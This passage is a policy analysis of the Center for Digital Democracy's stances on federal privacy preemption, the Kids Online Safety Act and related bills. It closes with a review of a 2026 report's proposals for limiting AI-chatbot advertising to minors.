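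CDD has not explained the difference between its two positions. Fitzgerald said that EPIC disagreed with the preemption in both bills but supported them because their rules were largely stronger than state law. CDD may have reasoned similarly about ADPPA, then applied the same principle to APRA and found its terms too weak.

Kopp's argument about changing technology applies equally to ADPPA, which weakens this explanation. If CDD already believed in 2022 that a federal law would go out of date without pressure from the states, it signed despite that belief.

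Timing could explain why CDD accepted preemption in ADPPA but criticised it in APRA. By August 2022 a committee had approved ADPPA, and the realistic alternative was no law. CDD criticised APRA ten days after its sponsors released a first draft, when asking for changes carried little risk, and it did not say that it would oppose the final bill over preemption. The most likely explanation is that CDD preferred a floor all along but thought ADPPA was worth the concession.

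### State AI laws and COPPA 2.0

In 2025, Congress considered preempting state laws without offering federal protections in return. The House passed a budget bill, H.R. 1, that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. A Senate committee then changed the proposal to make states choose between regulating AI and receiving broadband funding.

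CDD signed a letter asking the Senate to remove the ban. The Leadership Conference and its co-signers warned that the ban could block laws in Colorado, Washington and Virginia that require testing or accuracy standards for facial recognition, and could eliminate state consumer privacy laws. The chatbot rule would probably have been blocked too, with no federal rule to replace it. The signers also objected that Congress had not adopted comprehensive safeguards of its own, so a group could sign the letter and still accept preemption as part of a strong federal law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

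CDD's response to the Senate's passage of COPPA 2.0, the children's privacy bill, shows its own preference more clearly. Kopp praised the bill, which set a federal minimum, for letting states "enact and enforce stronger protections for children and teens" and so continue to lead as new risks emerge. She had made the same argument against APRA.

### The SECURE Data Act

House Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act (H.R. 8413) in April 2026 with the broader kind of ceiling. The bill would ban any state law that "relates to the provisions of this Act", as quoted in *The SECURE Data Act*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, in *SECURE Data Act*, expected this ban to displace state consumer privacy laws, data broker registries and possibly some industry-specific laws.

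The California Privacy Protection Agency's *H.R. 8413, The SECURE Data Act* (2026) gives examples of protections people could lose. Twelve states require businesses to honour a browser signal that opts a person out of data sales on every site they visit. The bill doesn't require this and instead orders a three-year study of the idea. California also launched a tool in January 2026 that lets residents ask all registered data brokers to delete their data at once, and more than 280,000 people signed up within a few months. The agency wants federal law to set minimum protections that states can exceed. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Leads Coalition in Opposing Federal Legislation* (2026) announced that 18 attorneys general and state agencies also opposed the bill. Fitzgerald called the bill worse than having no federal privacy law, because it combined weaker rules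 than ADPPA and APRA with broader preemption.

Business groups support preemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Secure Data Act State and Local Chamber Letter* (2026), dozens of local chambers said that the bill builds on a framework 20 states have already adopted and would spare small businesses the confusion of differing laws. But uniformity does not determine how strict the federal rule should be. A law requiring companies to honour the browser signal would also be uniform.

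All 11 of the bill's sponsors are Republicans. At the end of August, nearly three months after the subcommittee hearing, LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee, and searches in early December found no later action. If Congress does not pass it before its current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

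Searches, including of CDD's newsroom, also found no CDD position on the SECURE Data Act, and CDD did not name the bill when it called for a strong federal privacy law in August 2026. EPIC's opposition is not evidence of CDD's view, even though the two groups often sign the same letters. CDD's earlier statements suggest that it would object to the preemption clause, which is broader than the one it criticised in 2024. The clause could also affect CDD's current work in the states. Kopp's 2026 report, addressed to California, proposes banning advertising to children in AI products. If California passed such a law, companies could argue that it "relates to" the federal act.

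## The Kids Online Safety Act and children's privacy

CDD has backed the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) more steadily than either of the comprehensive privacy bills, and its complaints have been that some versions were too weak. Some of its allies on APRA thought KOSA went much too far, and doubted that a law could make platforms safer for children without pushing companies to censor speech and check everyone's age.

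### What the Senate bill required

ADPPA and APRA regulated what companies do with data, whereas KOSA mostly regulates how they design their products. The version the Senate passed in July 2024 applied to social networks, online video games, messaging apps and video streaming services that people under 17 were likely to use.

The bill's main provision was a duty of care, which required platforms to use reasonable care in their design features to prevent and reduce listed harms to minors. These harms included eating disorders, suicidal behaviour, bullying, sexual exploitation, addiction-like use, and deceptive marketing or other financial harms. The term "design features" covered features that keep minors on a service or bring them back, such as autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations.

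Suppose a video app detects that a 14-year-old lingers on dieting clips and queues up increasingly extreme ones. Under the bill's duty of care, the FTC could have asked what the company had done to stop its recommendation system from producing that sequence. The duty was not aimed at the app for hosting any single clip.

KOSA would also have required platforms to give users they knew were minors the most protective privacy and safety settings by default, such as limits on who could message them, and to let these users either turn off personalised recommendations or restrict the categories they covered. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly US users would have had to publish a yearly report on the risks to minors, based on an independent audit. ADPPA was less strict, since it would have let companies assess their own algorithms and decide whether to publish a summary.

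COPPA 2.0 deals with data, and the Senate combined it with KOSA for the July 2024 vote. According to the Center for Digital Democracy's *Statement Regarding the U.S. Senate Vote to Advance the Kids Online Safety* (2024), the package would extend COPPA's protections to teenagers under 17, ban targeted advertising to children and teenagers, and limit the data companies collect about them. In the dieting example, KOSA would address the queue of clips, and COPPA 2.0 would stop the app from using the girl's viewing history to show her ads for meal-replacement drinks. An advertiser could still show the same ad to everyone who watches a dieting video, because that is contextual rather than targeted advertising.

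### CDD's support from 2022 to 2024

A Senate committee approved both bills in July 2022. In Common Dreams' *Statement of Advocates Fairplay, American Academy of Pediatrics, Center for Digital Democracy*, Chester urged the full Senate to act and warned that without the bills platforms would keep surveilling and manipulating children. When senators reintroduced KOSA in May 2023, Kopp said it would address unfair digital marketing and make platforms adopt "better design choices". After the sponsors revised the bill in February 2024, Kopp (2024) endorsed the new text in *CDD supports revisions to Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA)* and asked Congress to pass it promptly.

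By April 2024 the House had its own version, and the Center for Digital Democracy asked for three amendments. The House bill applied the duty of care only to the largest platforms, and CDD wanted it to cover all of them, including video game companies. Otherwise a mid-sized game company that sells random prizes to 12-year-olds might have owed them no such duty. But a small forum without lawyers might then find it easier to ban teenagers than to work out what reasonable care means.

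CDD also wanted to replace "compulsive usage" with "patterns of use that indicate or encourage addiction-like behaviors". The broader wording would have made it easier for the FTC to act against a feature that encourages overuse, such as a reward for logging in every day, before anyone had shown that children were using the app compulsively. Finally, CDD asked to keep financial harms in the duty of care, the part closest to its usual concern with marketing. All three amendments would have brought the House bill closer to the Senate's.

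The Senate passed the combined package by 91 votes to 3 on 30 July 2024. Kopp called the vote "a milestone" and stressed that most of the safeguards would apply without families having to do anything. This is consistent with CDD's long-standing distrust of notice and consent. A House committee approved altered versions of both bills that September, but the full House did not vote on them, so senators reintroduced KOSA in May 2025.

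### The censorship objection

The ACLU and Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, were CDD's allies on APRA but opposed KOSA because of its list of harms. Whether a post contributes to depression or an eating disorder depends largely on its content, so a platform with a duty to prevent those harms has to judge posts by their content.

The platform also can't be sure what the FTC will consider reasonable. Hiding a post about recovering from anorexia costs the company almost nothing, but recommending a post that the FTC later links to a child's illness could be very expensive. The cautious choice is to hide the whole subject from minors, including recovery stories. Critics worried especially about material for gay and transgender teenagers, because FTC leaders who disapproved of it could claim that it causes anxiety or depression.

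Supporters replied that the February 2024 revisions had dealt with this objection. The revised duty applied to design features and left minors free to search for whatever they wanted. The sponsors also took enforcement of the duty away from state attorneys general and left it to the FTC, so that a single state's politicians could not use the duty against speech they disliked.

This answer is good for some features, since a company can turn off autoplay or stop sending notifications at night without reading any posts. It is weaker for recommendations, because nobody can tell whether a system promotes eating disorders without looking at what it recommends. The freedom to search also mainly helps teenagers who already know what to look for.

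Supporters had not always distinguished between design and content in this way. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Advocates pledge support for landmark bill requiring online platforms to protect kids* (2023), a joint release with Fairplay and other groups, described the duty as requiring platforms to "eliminate or mitigate the impact of harmful content". Kopp's quotation in the release, however, was about design.

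Searches found no CDD statement from those years that directly answers the censorship objection. The closest to a reply is Kopp's (2026) defense, in *The Persuasion Pipeline*, of her own proposals for regulating AI marketing. She compared rules on product design to car safety standards, and noted that a federal appeals court had upheld California's limits on addictive feeds for minors in 2025. She also argued that courts had struck down other child-safety rules for being too vague, not for regulating design.

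Her argument supports KOSA's default settings, which are fairly specific. It supports the duty of care less, because a company could argue that "reasonable care" to prevent depression is vague. CDD's preferred wording on addiction-like behaviour would probably make that problem slightly worse.

### Knowing who is a child

Critics also expected KOSA to lead to age checks. The bill did not require them, but many of its protections applied only to users a platform knew to be minors, so the scope of those protections depended on what counted as knowing.

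If a law applies only when a company has actual knowledge that a user is a minor, the company has a reason not to find out. The Senate's version of KOSA also counted knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances", and in April 2024 CDD asked the House to adopt that standard. For example, a user might give her birth year as 1998 but post every week about her ninth-grade homework. The company could point to the birth year to deny actual knowledge, but under the Senate's standard the FTC could argue that the posts made her age obvious.

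A company worried that it should have known a user was a minor has a reason to check every user's age. Suppose a platform has 100 million users, including 10 million minors, and its software flags as minors 90 per cent of the actual minors and 5 per cent of the adults. That comes to 9 million minors and 4.5 million adults. A third of the flagged users are therefore adults, who must either accept a teenager's settings or prove their age, perhaps with a passport or a face scan.

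The Center for Digital Democracy (CDD) is concerned that companies themselves determine which users are minors. In August 2026, Meta settled with state attorneys general, agreeing to pay roughly $17 billion over ten years, close Instagram overnight for minors' accounts and remove "like" counts. CDD's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) welcomed these changes but objected that much of the settlement depended on Meta correctly identifying minors with its own systems, when it had a commercial interest in the result.

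In March, Kopp had said that most major platforms "already know which of their users are children" and avoid identifying them because of the obligations that follow. The two statements are consistent if companies can usually tell which users are children but have little reason to admit it. There is some evidence that they can tell. Kopp's 2026 report notes that OpenAI now estimates users' ages from their behaviour, and that Meta moves suspected teenagers into protected accounts even if they gave an adult birthdate. These practices show that companies can estimate age, but not that the estimates are accurate enough to avoid wrongly flagging adults.

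CDD does not oppose age checks altogether. In a March 2026 letter, CDD, EPIC and Fairplay criticised an FTC policy that let general-audience websites collect personal information from every user, including children, without parental consent, to work out who was a child. Like the critics, the three groups treated age checks as a privacy risk, but they wanted to regulate the checks through stronger rules on security, deletion and bias.

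### Two versions of KOSA in 2026

The House and Senate now have competing bills. On 29 June 2026 the House voted 267 to 117 to pass the KIDS Act (H.R. 7757), a package that includes a revised KOSA. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* that the package left out the duty of care, which senators consider essential. Senator Richard Blumenthal, one of KOSA's two lead sponsors, had already called the House version "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). State attorneys general also opposed the House package.

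The House dropped the duty of care, the provision that the bill's supporters valued most, and still faced opposition from both supporters and civil liberties critics. In *The House Passed The KIDS Act—The Senate Should Reject It*, McKinney (2026) argued for the Electronic Frontier Foundation that the package "seeks to control Americans' web browsing and private messaging".

The Senate had passed COPPA 2.0 separately by March 2026. On 5 August, a Senate committee unanimously approved the Senate's version of KOSA, according to *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026). The committee advanced four child-safety bills that day. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* noted that several senators had called the House package "toothless". Searches in early December found no later Senate vote on KOSA and no agreement between the chambers.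 Like the SECURE Data Act, these bills will lapse in early January unless they become law first.

Searches, including of CDD's newsroom, also found no CDD statement on the KIDS Act. In 2024 CDD objected to a duty of care that covered only the largest platforms, so it would presumably dislike a bill with no duty of care. It may still see some value in other parts of the package.

### What *The Persuasion Pipeline* found

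CDD's most recent work on children goes beyond both versions of KOSA. In August 2026 it published Kopp's report *The Persuasion Pipeline*, which describes six stages of AI marketing, from collecting data about children to measuring whether an advertisement worked. An appendix reviews the AI products of Meta, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Snap, xAI, Anthropic and TikTok.

Between April and June 2026, CDD compiled company announcements, help pages, trade press and academic studies on each product. It recorded whether the product showed advertisements, whether the company used conversations to target them, and what protections minors had. It labelled the certainty of its findings high, medium or low. High meant the company or strong public documentation had confirmed a practice, and medium meant the evidence was strong but indirect. CDD relied on public evidence and did not test the products,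 so it could easily have missed practices that companies keep secret.

Kopp discloses that she used Anthropic's Claude to find sources and draft text, and says she read every cited source herself. Of the nine companies, the report credits only Anthropic with a public commitment to stay free of advertising. The overlap is a little awkward but probably matters little here, because anyone can check a public commitment.

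Seven companies, all except Anthropic and TikTok, are confirmed or likely to show advertisements in AI chats, use chats to target advertisements elsewhere, or both. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, with personalisation on by default in the US. Meta does not put advertisements in its chatbot, but since December 2025 it has used chatbot conversations to target advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Google's case is less certain. It shows advertisements in its AI search product, but the Gemini app had none as of June 2026, and Google denies using Gemini chats for advertising.

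The figure also does not mean that seven companies target children in this way. OpenAI has said it will not show advertisements during its test to users it predicts are under 18, and Meta excludes users it recognises as minors from its chat-based targeting. Kopp objects that these protections fail whenever a company mistakes a child for an adult.

### Advertising without a profile

Kopp also argues that the newest systems can influence a child without creating the kind of record that privacy laws regulate. Suppose a 14-year-old opens a shopping chatbot without logging in and types that her skin looks terrible and the school dance is on Friday. A model trained on millions of other people's conversations groups her with users who are anxious about their appearance and likely to buy soon. It recommends an acne cream in a sympathetic tone, because that tone has worked on similar users. The company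 then deletes the conversation.

The company never established that she was 14, so a law based on knowledge of age might not apply. She has no stored profile to inspect or delete. Collecting less data about her would not help much either, because the model learned its technique from other people.

The gap is real but probably narrower than Kopp suggests. The girl's message is data, and a law like APRA could have covered it if the company linked it to her account or device, even briefly. Kopp accepts that privacy law applies when the data identifies a child. To find out whether the girl bought the cream, the company would also need to connect the sale to the chat, which will often involve an identifier.

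The exception for contextual advertising may be a bigger problem. Privacy bills tend to allow advertisements that match a web page because the page reveals little about any one reader, but a chat message can reveal a great deal. Kopp points out that the CHATBOT Act, a 2026 Senate bill, would ban the use of minors' personal data for targeted advertising but exempt marketing that responds to the user's latest prompt. This exemption could allow the acne cream recommendation even if the company knew the girl's age.

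### The four proposals

Kopp proposes to regulate what AI systems may do to minors as well as the data companies hold. Companies would first have to disclose what their systems are built to maximise, such as clicks or purchases, and make advertising recognisable to young people. The Senate's KOSA would require platforms to disclose what their content-ranking systems maximise, but the requirement would not cover advertising systems or chatbots. Even with such disclosure, a company could truthfully answer "purchases" and reveal very little about how its system produces them.

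She next proposes banning some practices outright. At a minimum she would ban targeted advertising to children, but she would prefer to ban all advertising directed at them, which goes further than COPPA 2.0. She concedes that the wider ban could be challenged under the First Amendment. In 2001, for example, a state lost a Supreme Court case over its restrictions on advertising tobacco near schools, because the rules kept too much truthful information from adults.

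She would also ban systems aimed at minors from optimising for how persuadable a user is or inferring emotions for commercial purposes. It is hard to say where such a ban should stop, because a shop that tries two headlines and keeps the one that sells more is also learning what persuades people. A ban that includes this kind of testing would cover most online advertising that children see. Otherwise, lawmakers will have to define how much a system may learn about persuasion.

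The most ambitious proposal would replace knowledge standards with a test of outcomes. If a system's outputs disproportionately reached minors, the company would have to show that it had taken adequate steps to prevent the banned practices. Disproportionate reach alone would not break the law. The idea comes from disparate impact cases in civil rights law. It would stop the company in the acne cream example from defending itself by saying it didn't know the girl's age. This is a considerable change from 2024, when CDD asked for a better knowledge standard.

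The word "disproportionate" could exclude services that many minors use. Suppose a social network has 200 million users, 10 per cent of them minors, and a game has 1 million users, 60 per cent of them minors. The game would clearly meet the test, with 600,000 minors. The network might not, although it reaches 20 million, because minors make up roughly a fifth of the US population. Elsewhere Kopp describes the standard as applying to systems that reach "large numbers of children", which is a different test and would cover the network. Legislators would have to choose one test or include both.

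Kopp also says the outcome test "removes the age-verification debate". This is too optimistic, because somebody still has to estimate how many minors a system reaches. But a company could do this with a survey or statistical sample, which would be much less intrusive than checking every user.

Her last proposal would bar companies from feeding outside profiling data into a chatbot's conversations with a minor, or using those conversations to build profiles or train targeting systems, even with a parent's consent. It would also require independent audits of how commercial deals affect what the companies' models recommend.

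A company can't apply special rules to minors' conversations without knowing which users are minors, so this proposal brings back the problem of determining users' ages. Applying the rules to everyone would avoid that problem and protect adults too, but it would also end most profile-based advertising in chatbots, and companies would fight such rules much harder than rules limited to children.
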